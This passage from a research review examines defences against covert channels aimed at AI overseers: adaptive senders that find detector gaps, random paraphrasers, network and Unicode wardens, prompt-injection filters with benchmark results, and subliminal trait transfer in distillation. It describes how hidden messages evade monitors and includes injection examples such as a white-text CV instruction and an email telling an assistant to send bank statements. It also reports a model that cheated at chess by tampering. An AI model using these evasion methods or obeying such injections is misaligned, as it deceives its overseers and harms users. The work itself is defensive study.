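If half the values remain untouched, the receiver gets 75 percent of the bits right. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, that leaves 19 percent of the original capacity, which a sender can use by adding error correction.

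### Senders who look for the gap

If a detector misses one kind of payload, the sender can switch to that kind. Dimgba and Williams tested this over four rounds with 48 answers and the sensitive detector. After each round, the sender learned whether the complete payload had arrived. In the last round, across all 48 answers, a sender that kept repeating the same message delivered 10 bits, one that reacted to failure by trying another variant of the same method delivered 12, and one that switched between the token method and synonyms delivered 19.

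Every message that used the token method failed in the first round, so the switching sender moved to synonyms, an existing method that the detector often missed. Every payload that arrived complete, whatever the sender's strategy, used synonyms. Switching would have helped the sender much less under universal rewriting, which broke 103 of the 104 synonym payloads in the main experiment.

The evidence for the switching effect is weak. The advantage over simple repetition came from six of the 48 answers and was not statistically significant after Dimgba and Williams corrected for multiple comparisons. The sender could choose only from a fixed list of encodings, and 28 of the answers had only one usable synonym version. Most of these answers were also in the detector's training data. A sender that could develop new codes might gain far more, and the detector might do worse on unfamiliar text.

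### Wardens that change their rules

If a rewriter always turns the same input into the same output, a sender with a copy of it can test messages in advance. *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders* (2022) demonstrates this with images. Social networks compress uploaded images, which can destroy hidden data. A sender who knows the compressor can make only changes that survive it, and the receiver recovered the hidden data without error for all but one of the compressors in the study. A sender could try the same with a paraphraser, testing different wordings until the hidden data came through intact. This suggests making the rewriter unpredictable.

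In network security, *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018) tested a warden placed between a sender and a receiver that could hide data in packet headers in 50 different ways. The warden had one blocking rule for each technique. The sender and receiver used a second link, which the warden could not interfere with, to announce test packets and report which ones arrived. This showed them which techniques the warden was not blocking.

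A static warden with 95 percent of the rules permanently switched on made the transfer of 400 packets only 1 percent longer than having no warden, because the pair soon found the two or three techniques it never blocked. The dynamic warden had only 40 percent of the rules active at a time but chose a new random set every two seconds. The transfer then took about 25 percent longer than under the static warden, and the pair had to send up to 35 percent more packets. Staying with one technique instead of testing would not have helped them, because the warden would have blocked it 40 percent of the time and the transfer would have taken 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as long as with no warden.

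When the warden changed its rules every second, it used almost four times as much processor time as the static one. Changing them every ten seconds brought the load back to about the static warden's level and still made the transfer take at least 20 percent longer. Ordinary users could download a 100-megabyte file in about 7 percent less time than under the static warden, because their packets had to pass fewer rules.

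In *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels*, Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk (2021) chose which rules to activate by observing traffic instead of at random. Their warden also checks packets against inactive rules, and activates a rule once enough packets match it. In its fastest configuration, one match was enough. Sending 400 hidden packets took 29 percent longer than under the randomly changing warden, and sending 100 took 43 percent longer. The processor load nearly doubled. In a separate simulation with half the techniques blocked, sending 100 packets took 110 seconds without a warden, 141 with a static one, 216 with a random one and 343 with the adaptive one.

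The best warden in these studies was more predictable than some others. Chourib and colleagues describe it as deterministic, since it responds to what the sender does. But it had a rule that recognised each hiding technique exactly, and no detector for synonym codes is nearly that accurate.

### Random paraphrases

Dimgba and Williams made their paraphraser unpredictable by letting it choose at random among likely words instead of always taking the most likely one. They rewrote each text three times with different random seeds. All 312 rewrites of token-choice messages broke the payload. Synonym payloads survived 10 of 312 rewrites (3.2 percent), compared with 1 of 104 (1 percent) under the fixed paraphraser. In the four-round test, the switching sender delivered 20 bits in the last round against the random paraphraser and 19 against the fixed one. These differences are too small to show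 that randomness weakened the defense, but there is no sign of a lasting benefit.

The results for networks might not carry over to paraphrasers. A network warden changes its rules partly because it doesn't have time to apply them all. Mazurczyk and colleagues estimate that a processor core handling a million packets a second has time for about 30 rules per packet, and they expect the number of hiding techniques to keep growing. Rotating the rules ensures that no technique works for long. A paraphraser can disturb word choice, sentence structure and punctuation in one pass, so it has less need to rotate.

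The random paraphraser also varied less than the network warden. The model and its instructions stayed the same, and only the word choice changed between runs. If the model tends to leave technical terms alone, it will probably do so with every random seed. Switching between paraphrasers would be closer to changing the rules.

Unpredictability also works by making the sender's knowledge obsolete. The network pair tested 50 techniques continuously, so a change of rules made their list of open techniques out of date. The sender in the text experiment had very little knowledge to lose this way, because most answers had only one synonym version available. Paraphrasing, random or not, also had no effect on the messages that the detector let through.

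The two fields also measure success differently. In the network experiments, all 400 packets eventually arrived, and the benefit was the delay, which gives other defences more time to notice the traffic. Delay helps much less when the payload is a single bit that indicates which of two options another model should choose.

### Repeated attempts

Randomness can also help a persistent sender. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied defences that add random noise to images before a model classifies them. They call the problem the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If an attack succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *N* attempts is

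1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

A payload that survives one random rewrite in ten has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. A fixed rewriter gives the same result every time, so resending the same message achieves nothing. In the text experiment, the synonym payload survived 3.2 percent of the random rewrites, but for 6.7 percent of the answers it survived at least one of three attempts.

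Repeated attempts are less useful for sending a hidden message than for attacking an image classifier, where one success is enough, because the receiver must also work out which copy arrived intact. A long payload can include a few check bits for this, but a payload of one to four bits has no room for them. The overseer could compute the random seed from a secret key and the message, so that identical messages always receive identical rewrites, but the sender could get around this by changing a comma.

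Lucas and colleagues also found that most of the protection in the image defences they studied did not come from randomness. When they made three of these defences deterministic by fixing the noise, two protected about as well as before. The third classified 67 percent of the attacked images correctly, down from 88 percent, but alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83 percent. A paraphraser might likewise get most of whatever benefit randomness has from a small set of fixed variants.

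Random defences are also harder to test. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated defences against prompts designed to make a model misbehave. An attack that adapted to the defence reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to nearly zero. Some random defences still appeared more than 60 percent robust, although the researchers expected their true robustness to be quite low. The attack had trouble optimising against random changes, so it may have missed prompts that would have succeeded. A random paraphraser could seem more robust than it is for the same reason. The overseer could also test it with a fixed seed that the attacker knows, which would give a more pessimistic estimate.

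## Can outside text, files and images be cleaned before a capable model reads them?

An overseer can clean outside material safely if it knows how much precision the reader needs. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) calls this the minimal requisite fidelity, a level of detail that is enough for a message's users but too low to preserve anything hidden in it. Suppose a weather station reports 18.3742 degrees and its users need only whole degrees. The last four digits could carry about 13 hidden bits. A warden can remove them by rounding every reading to the nearest degree, with no loss to users.

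That level is much easier to find for some kinds of material than for others. Fisk and colleagues distinguish structured carriers, such as network traffic, from unstructured ones, such as images. A published specification defines what each field of a network packet means, so a warden can work out which changes are harmless. There is no specification for which details of a photograph matter, so the warden has to go by what people can see. The warden can add a little noise to a photograph without spoiling it, but one wrong bit in a packet's address sends the packet to the wrong computer. Prose is difficult in both ways, because nobody has specified which details of an email its reader needs, and deleting the word "not" can reverse the email's meaning.

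### Network packets

Every internet packet begins with a header that holds addresses and other delivery information, including a 16-bit identification number. Routers sometimes split a large packet into fragments, and the number tells the receiving computer which fragments belong together. The sender may choose almost any number, so an attacker who controls the sending computer can put 16 bits of stolen data there. In *NetWarden*, Xing, Kang and Chen tested their warden against an attacker who wants to steal a 2,048-bit encryption key, which would fit in the identification fields of only 128 packets.

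A monitor can read the number but can't tell a piece of the key from an ordinary value, because both look random. A warden doesn't need to tell them apart, because the receiving computer uses the number only to match fragments. The warden can give each packet a new random number, as long as all fragments of one packet get the same one. In Hopper and colleagues' terms, the warden may replace any value with any other, so δ = 1 and no bits survive. NetWarden eliminated this channel completely.

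Some fields need more care, such as the sequence numbers that let a receiver put data in order. The sender chooses the starting number, and later packets count upwards from it. That choice can carry 32 bits of hidden data per connection. If the warden changed the number in the first packet alone, the connection would fail. NetWarden also closes this channel completely, by replacing the starting number, recording the difference, and applying it to every later packet.

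The receive window is even harder to clean. A computer uses this field to report how much data it can accept, and the number changes as its memory fills and empties. The warden can't replace it with a random number, because the other computer uses it to set its sending speed. NetWarden instead rounds the number down by clearing its last bits. This cut the hidden data each packet could carry from 16 bits to 2, so stealing the key would take 1,024 packets instead of 128.

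Rounding down slows transfers, because the other computer is told there is less room than there is and sends data more slowly. In one long transfer, the sending rate fell by 40 percent, and across all transfers the average completion time rose by 28.4 percent. Xing and colleagues compensate by enlarging the announced window in some packets. The warden stores any data that arrives too early and delivers it when the receiver is ready. With this compensation, transfers took 0.4 percent longer than with no defence.

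NetWarden disrupts messages that attackers encode in the gaps between packets by holding back suspicious traffic and releasing it in bursts. This reduces the receiver's accuracy to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Without compensation for the delays, the average transfer took 9.8 percent longer and the worst affected took 47.7 percent longer. With compensation, the figures were 0.06 and 1.8 percent. NetWarden's edits to identification and sequence numbers didn't slow transfers at all. It ran in the hardware of a network switch and added at most about 100 nanoseconds to a packet's journey.

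These results are about as good as cleaning gets, but they depend on someone having written a rule for each hiding place. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, observe that each countermeasure is closely tied to one hiding method, which makes general countermeasures hard to design. Changing the rules over time helps when a warden has too many to apply at once. NetWarden also leaves the contents of packets alone, so if a web page contains a hidden message, the warden delivers the page unchanged.

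### Invisible characters

Text files have one layer that resembles a packet header. The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character that computers can display, and to some that are normally invisible. One group of invisible "tag" characters mirrors the English letters, digits and punctuation marks, so someone can write a complete sentence that most software doesn't display. Another group, the variation selectors, sets which form of the preceding character is displayed. There are 256 of them, one for every possible value of a byte, so a sender can attach an entire file to a single visible letter.

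A person looking at the screen can't see the invisible characters, but a language model receives them with the rest of the text and may be able to read them. A monitor that lists character codes finds them easily, as the scanner in Dimgba and Williams's experiment did, and deleting them is just as easy.

Blanket deletion damages legitimate text, however, because each of these characters has a proper use:

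- The zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. Standard Persian spelling requires it inside many words, and without it those words are misspelled.
- The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one. Without it, a family turns into a row of separate people.
- The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by invisible tag letters that name the region. If a program deletes the letters, Scotland, England and Wales all get the same black flag.
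- Variation selectors distinguish between forms of some Chinese characters, including forms that occur in Japanese personal names.

Unicode also defines several kinds of normalisation, which replace equivalent characters with a standard form. The mildest kind merges different encodings of the same character. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a sender could hide a bit in the choice between them. Merging the two closes that channel with almost no harm to the text. A stronger kind, called NFKC, also merges characters that differ in style, such as the wide letters in Japanese typesetting and their ordinary counterparts. It also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so a model reading a cleaned physics paper would see 106 instead of 10⁶, which is a million.

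Even NFKC leaves tag characters in place, and it does not replace the Cyrillic "а" with the identical-looking Latin "a". An overseer needs separate rules for tag characters and look-alikes. A rule that converted every Cyrillic look-alike would ruin any text in Russian.

The minimal requisite fidelity of a text therefore depends on its language and purpose. A rewriter can remove every invisible character from an English price list. In mixed material, it can keep each one only where it serves a function, such as a non-joiner between Persian letters, or tag letters that follow a black flag and name a real region. A writer can still hide a little information by including or omitting a non-joiner where readers would accept both spellings, but can no longer hide whole sentences.

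### Pictures

Whitehead, in *Towards Eliminating Steganographic Communication*, tested image cleaning on 26 publicly available programs that hide files in pictures. He argued that if a program can change part of a picture without anyone noticing, a warden can too. His sanitiser takes all the bits in which these programs might store data, such as the least significant bit of each pixel, and replaces them with a version encrypted under a random key. If it flipped every bit instead, the receiver could recover the hidden file by flipping them all back, even though flipping looks more destructive at first.

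Whitehead used 26 steganography programs to hide text, documents and software in pictures, sanitised the pictures at three strengths, and then tried to extract the hidden files. The weakest setting destroyed the payloads from most of the programs, and the two stronger settings destroyed them all. He saw no difference in the pictures at any setting. Cleaning a two-megapixel picture took less than half a second. Simply opening and resaving each picture destroyed some payloads in JPEG files, because JPEG compression discards fine detail, but had no effect on uncompressed pictures.

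He wanted to preserve watermarks, which help owners prove that a picture is theirs. Most survived the weakest setting, but more disappeared as the strength increased. Watermarks are short enough to repeat many times across a picture, and a sender can repeat a short payload in the same way, so their survival should worry an overseer.

The test also favoured the warden, because the programs hid data in known places and their makers had not designed them to withstand this sanitiser. *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders* showed that a sender who knows how a website will compress a picture can hide data in changes that survive the compression. Whitehead acknowledges that his sanitiser would need updating whenever somebody finds a new hiding place.

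Generative purification works without a list of hiding places. A model that has learned what pictures normally look like blurs, covers or adds noise to part of a picture, then fills in plausible detail. This removes any payload in the detail it replaces, however the sender hid it. Zhang and colleagues attacked image watermarks this way, by repainting small squares of the picture.

However, the purification model invents the new detail, and it has to invent more when it discards more of the original. This rarely matters for leaves in a landscape, but on a scanned invoice the model might turn a blurred 3 into a clear 8. Purification therefore suits photographs better than documents, X-rays or maps, where small marks carry needed information.

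Pictures can also contain writing. A person may miss pale lettering in the corner of a screenshot that a model can read, and compression will probably preserve it because it is part of the visible image. The overseer can extract the words with text-recognition software, but then has to decide what to do with them, as with any other outside text.

### Instructions that a model might obey

Prompt injection means placing an instruction in material that a model will read, so that the model obeys the instruction instead of its user. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, give the example of a job applicant whose CV includes an instruction to call this candidate the best fit for the position. The applicant may print the instruction in white on white so that the employer doesn't see it, but it is still an ordinary English sentence to a program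 that reads the file's text.

Such an instruction is usually unwanted without being hidden, at least from a monitor. This changes what a rewriter has to know.

| Payload | Hidden from a person? | Hidden from a monitor? | What the rewriter has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in a packet's identification number | Yes | Yes, it looks like any other number | The rules of the protocol |
| Data in the fine detail of a photograph | Yes | Often | Which detail viewers need |
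| Invisible characters | Yes | No | Which languages and symbols need them |
| White text on a white background | Yes | No | What the user's task is |
| An instruction in plain view | No | No, but it may look legitimate | What the user's task is |

Paraphrasing alone does little against the last two, because the instruction is part of the text's meaning. A faithful paraphrase of "send the bank statements to this address" still asks for the bank statements. Early results for paraphrasing looked better because researchers tested it on a different problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) studied seemingly nonsensical strings, found by automated search, that made models comply with harmful requests. Because these strings depended on their exact form, paraphrasing often broke them, and so could retokenisation, which splits words into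 smaller pieces than the model normally receives, but neither change makes a plainly worded instruction harder to follow.

Later rewriters therefore delete as well as reword. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes as a defence a paraphraser prompted to remove any commands or instruction-like language. But ordinary documents such as recipes, forms and to-do lists also contain instructions. Wang and colleagues trained an early version of their filter without giving it the user's request. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email or booking travel, by discarding every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones that the tasks required.

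### Four filters

DataFilter is a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It takes the user's request along with the outside text and copies out the text without anything that looks like an injection. To train it, Wang and colleagues took ordinary requests with accompanying texts and inserted an instruction from an unrelated example at the start, middle or end of the text. The filter learned to reproduce the original text. They also included untouched texts so that it would learn to leave those alone.

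Early versions of the filter sometimes made up text after deleting an injection, because language models learn to continue whatever they read. Wang and colleagues corrected this by adding training texts that break off abruptly, which the filter had to copy without completing. Data from other programs often comes in labelled fields, and rewriting the whole block can break the format. The researchers' software therefore filters each field separately and then reassembles the data.

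*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a 279-million-parameter model to label each token as part of an instruction to an AI system or not. A short program then deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. The model cannot generate text. Das and colleagues wanted it to recognise instructions without being able to follow them, since an attacker could otherwise give orders to the filter. One training example is an email that asks John to post his application and make a payment, then tells his email assistant to send his bank statements to a stranger. The filter should delete only the part addressed to the assistant.

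*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes Soft Instruction Control, software that inspects incoming text for instructions that could affect the agent (a model that acts by using other programs). It rewrites, masks or removes what it finds, then inspects the result again. If instructions remain after a fixed number of rounds, the agent stops. A second round can catch what the first one missed, but a document that legitimately consists of instructions might stop the agent. In the paper's worst-case analysis, a strong attacker still succeeds 15 percent of the time.

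The simplest of the four is the "firewall" that Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It places a general-purpose language model between the agent and its tools, such as programs for searching the web or reading email. This model is prompted to remove anything meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task, and to return the rest in its original format. A second filter can remove private data from what the agent sends to its tools. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), the first filter alone reduced attack success to close to zero on three benchmarks, AgentDojo, Tau-Bench and InjecAgent, and the agent could still do most of its ordinary work.

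The results for DataFilter and the stronger of two CommandSans versions come from AgentDojo. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it. "Ordinary tasks completed" refers to runs without any attack.

| Defence | Model that reads the cleaned text | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 42.5% → 1.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% |
| CommandSans | GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
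| CommandSans | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% → 0.7% | 88.7% → 84.5% |
| CommandSans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 0.8% | 79.4% → 74.2% |

The DataFilter row gives results for the most successful of four attack types, before and after filtering. Das and colleagues used only one of the four, in which the injected text is presented as an important message that the model must deal with first. DataFilter reduced the success rate of that type from 42.2 to 0.2 percent.

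Both filters clearly stop most of the benchmark's attacks, but how much they interfere with ordinary work is harder to judge. Of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, GPT-4o completed two fewer with DataFilter than without it. With CommandSans, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed four fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro five fewer, while GPT-4o completed eight more. There is no obvious reason why deleting text from harmless documents should help that much. Without any defence, GPT-4o completed 79 tasks in one study and 67 in the other, a bigger difference than either filter made. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's answers vary between runs even at the setting meant to prevent this. A change of four or five tasks may therefore be mostly chance.

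The benefit of cleaning depends on how often injections succeed against the model without it. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, CommandSans prevented about four successful attacks in every hundred attempts, but the model failed about four more of every hundred ordinary tasks. If few documents contain attacks, this is worthwhile only if a successful attack does far more harm than a failed task. All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and an overseer would have to repeat the measurement with the model it uses.

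Deleting part of a document is much less disruptive than blocking all of it. Das and colleagues compared their filter with a detector that stops the agent whenever it suspects an injection. The detector prevented every attack on GPT-4o, but the model completed only seven of the 97 ordinary tasks. The filters also add little time or expense. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds 4 percent to the time GPT-5.1 needs for a task and less than a tenth of a cent to the cost.

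In tests where attackers knew about the defence, success rates ranged from 3 percent or less for attacks written by hand to 83 percent for an automated search for ways past DataFilter.

### What the filters have to recognise

All four filters are active wardens in the sense that they change the text, but they differ from NetWarden, which replaces every identification number whether or not it looks suspicious. DataFilter and CommandSans copy most of the text unchanged and remove only what they detect as an instruction. An instruction they miss therefore reaches the model intact, which is also the weakness of rewriting only flagged messages.

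*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a method that relies less on a clear sign of an attack. It scores each sentence by how well it fits the user's request and how much it contradicts that request. It starts with the sentences that stand out and deletes them along with their neighbours and related sentences elsewhere. If none stands out, it starts with the highest-scoring sentence anyway, so clean documents may also lose a sentence.

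Some harmful content contains no instructions. On another benchmark, BIPIA, Das and colleagues found that CommandSans correctly removed malicious instructions from questions about computer code but left the malicious code itself in place, and the share of successful attacks fell only from 35.5 to 33 percent. These filters also miss a false price on a supplier's page or a poisoned training example that contains no command.

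The opposite error is to remove instructions that the reader needs. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that a filter like CommandSans might mistake the "shall" of a contract, or "management directs" in a financial report, for an order to the model, but does not test this. Das and colleagues trained CommandSans to spare instructions addressed to people, and their benchmarks showed no large loss, but the benchmarks included no legal or financial documents.

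The usual security scores can also miss such losses. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying an injected instruction either by treating it as information or by suppressing it. Both count as a successful defence, but only the first preserves the content. Suppose a user asks for a summary of customer complaints, and one customer has written "Tell your manager to refund everyone who bought this model." A filter that deletes the sentence gets full marks for security, but the user never learns about the demand. In Das and colleagues' own comparison, the filter restored texts with an inserted instruction exactly to the original 82 percent of the time. In the other cases, it either left some of the injection behind or removed something else.

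### Restricting what outside text can do

An overseer can also let the text through and limit its consequences. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on systems that label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the model derives from untrusted data also becomes untrusted. Before the agent takes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a payment, the software checks whether untrusted data could have influenced the decision. If so, it blocks the action or asks a person to approve it. The software doesn't have to recognise the malicious instruction, so it resembles NetWarden more than the text filters do. If the labels and rules are correct, the protection is provable.

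Systems of this type reduce task completion more than the filters do. Earlier ones completed up to 30 percent fewer tasks on AgentDojo than an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because the defended agent is never allowed to ask for help, while the undefended agent in effect has unlimited human approval. They suggest counting how often each agent needs a person. Their own agent, which knows the security rules and takes them into account when planning, completed up to 9 percent more tasks without human help than the best earlier system and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

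One way to keep untrusted text away from the decisions is to use two models. The first plans the work and never sees the text. The second reads the text but can't act, and it can return only a restricted answer, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. If the list has eight entries, each answer carries at most 3 bits, however cleverly an attacker writes the document. The attacker may still be able to influence which entry the second model chooses.

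An overseer that only needs to compare suppliers can reduce each web page to a product code, a price and a delivery date. Keeping only these fields gives prose something like the minimal requisite fidelity of a packet header. A whole-dollar price below $1,000 can carry about 10 bits, far too few for an instruction in plain English, but the price may still be false.

The approach works only when the overseer knows in advance what the task needs from the text. If a user asks an agent to carry out the ten items on a list that arrived by email, the agent needs the instructions themselves. Kolluri and colleagues' agent can then ask the user to endorse the whole email once instead of approving each item. The user has to read the list carefully, because after the endorsement the agent treats every item on it as trusted.

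## Does rewriting training data keep hidden traits out of the trained model?

When developers train a student model on text written by a teacher model, the training data is the message and the student is the receiver. In published experiments, rewriting this data usually weakened hidden traits in the student but did not reliably remove them. The most effective rewrites also left the student with much less of the skill that the developer wanted it to learn.

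### Owls in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted answers, which removed 23 to 38 percent of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

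Preferences also passed through code and worked solutions to math problems. Cloud and colleagues trained other teachers to behave badly in general, and these teachers passed on that tendency through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, extended the finding to skills and more complex behaviour. They trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated everyday questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27 to 60 percent. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. After training on that teacher's number lists, a student tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

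In the chess experiment, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text alone. Rewriting the text prevents this kind of training, because the probabilities apply only to the teacher's exact text. The student in the letter-counting experiment learned from text alone.

### How unrelated data can carry a trait

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one task also changes how it does others. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and *b* sets how strongly it favors owls. When the model continues a number list, its output is *a* + 0.1*b*. The student starts with both parameters at zero and outputs 0, while the teacher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 and outputs 0.1. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output. For every 0.1 it adds to the student's *a*, it adds 0.01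 to *b*, so as the student gets closer to the teacher's numbers, it also favors owls slightly more.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let *J* describe how strongly each parameter affects the output for a given input. The two outputs then differ by about *J*Δ. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

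Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it as saying that one small enough step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

The theorem covers only a single training step from a shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three more with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognised 55 percent of real digits, compared with about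 10 percent for guessing.

The steps that trained the student were almost unrelated to the steps that would have taught it digits, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small part of each step that pointed toward learning digits, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent. A developer could not normally do this, because calculating what to remove requires knowing the trait.

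The shared starting point matters because the link between numbers and owls is arbitrary. In the tiny model, a different design might output *a* − 0.1*b*, and the same training data would then make the student like owls less. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different starting point.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect inside language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which makes the teacher favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers develops a similar shift, which makes it favour cats too. Other models represent cats differently, so the same numbers don't produce that shift in them.

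The effect on numbers is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it vanished when they updated all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The effect also weakened when the student's standing instructions differed from those used in training. One student named wolves 50 percent of the time when the instructions called it Qwen, as they had in training, but only 20 percent of the time when they called it ChatGPT. The original model's rate was 9 percent.

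### There may be no message to scramble

An active warden normally has a specific hidden message to destroy, but subliminal learning may not involve one. Training on the teacher's data changes the student without the student decoding anything, and the teacher doesn't need to intend the change or have agreed on a code with the student.

Corrupting half the bits of an encryption key makes it useless unless the sender has added error correction, but a student model that loses half of its new preference for owls still prefers owls more than it did before training. The trait is also spread across thousands of examples, each of which may contribute almost nothing. The rewriter therefore has to remove a slight tendency from the whole dataset, and it can't tell whether it has succeeded by looking at any one example.

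The overseer has to train a student on the rewritten data and know what to test it for. Questions about animals will not reveal a tendency to cheat at chess. Reading the data does not solve this problem either. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

An attacker can also exploit the effect by giving a teacher model a chosen trait and publishing its output as training data, without having to design a code.

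### What rewriting removed

The earliest encouraging result came from *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025), which found that the transfer through numbers depends mostly on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving these tokens out of the training mostly prevented the transfer. Rewording the prompts while keeping the teacher's numbers also reduced it.

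In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They instructed a teacher, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered 52,000 everyday prompts in as few words as possible. The researchers discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 target-related patterns, then every answer in which another model, GPT-5.1-mini, detected any positive sentiment towards the target. They trained four students, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the remaining answers and asked each student in 50 different ways to name its favourite religion, president, leader or country.

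When GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer before training, the students named the target 36 percent of the time on average. Without paraphrasing, and with a random tenth of the data removed for comparison, they named it 56 percent of the time. Students trained on clean data named the target 0.25 percent of the time. Individual results varied a lot. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 percent, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 percent. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

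In the main comparison, paraphrasing still worked better than the strongest form of monitoring. For that monitoring, Draganov and colleagues told GPT-5.1-mini the target and exactly how the attack worked, and had it remove suspicious answers. It flagged less than 6 percent of the data for any target, and student models trained on the rest named the target 48 percent of the time.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, also measured whether the student learned what it was meant to learn. Their teacher, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, was better at mathematics than the student, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. They instructed the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants and had it answer everyday prompts and olympiad mathematics problems. They filtered out anything related to the animal, and used the student, before its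 training, to rewrite the answers.

They tried three kinds of rewriting. In the first, Llama reworded only the prompts. In the second, it paraphrased each answer as a whole. This tended to shorten long solutions considerably, so for the third they split the answers into chunks of about 1,400 characters and had Llama paraphrase each chunk separately. The table compares their results with those for *Phantom Transfer*. "Trait" is how often the student named the favoured animal or target.

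| Study | Rewritten part | Rewriter | Trait, before → after rewriting | Ordinary task, before → after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasanna and colleagues | Prompts only | Llama 3.3 70B | 34% → 22% | Mathematics: 77% → 78% |
| Prasanna and colleagues | Answers, in chunks | Llama 3.3 70B | 34% → 11% | Mathematics: 77% → 73% |
| Prasanna and colleagues | Whole answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 34% → 5% | Mathematics: 77% → 53% |
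| Draganov and colleagues | Whole answers | GPT-5.1-mini | 56% → 36% | Not part of the comparison |

Rewriting whole answers nearly removed the animal preference but also lost much of the improvement in mathematics. Rewriting in chunks looks like the best compromise for an overseer mainly worried about hidden traits. It removed about two thirds of the preference and lowered the mathematics score by four percentage points.

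### Why the results differ

Schrodi and colleagues and Draganov and colleagues rewrote different halves of the prompt-answer pairs. Rewording the prompts leaves the teacher's answers unchanged, but it can still block the trait when the answers are number lists, where Nief and colleagues found that the trait depends heavily on the exact context. When Prasanna and colleagues reworded the prompts for ordinary text, about two thirds of the preference remained.

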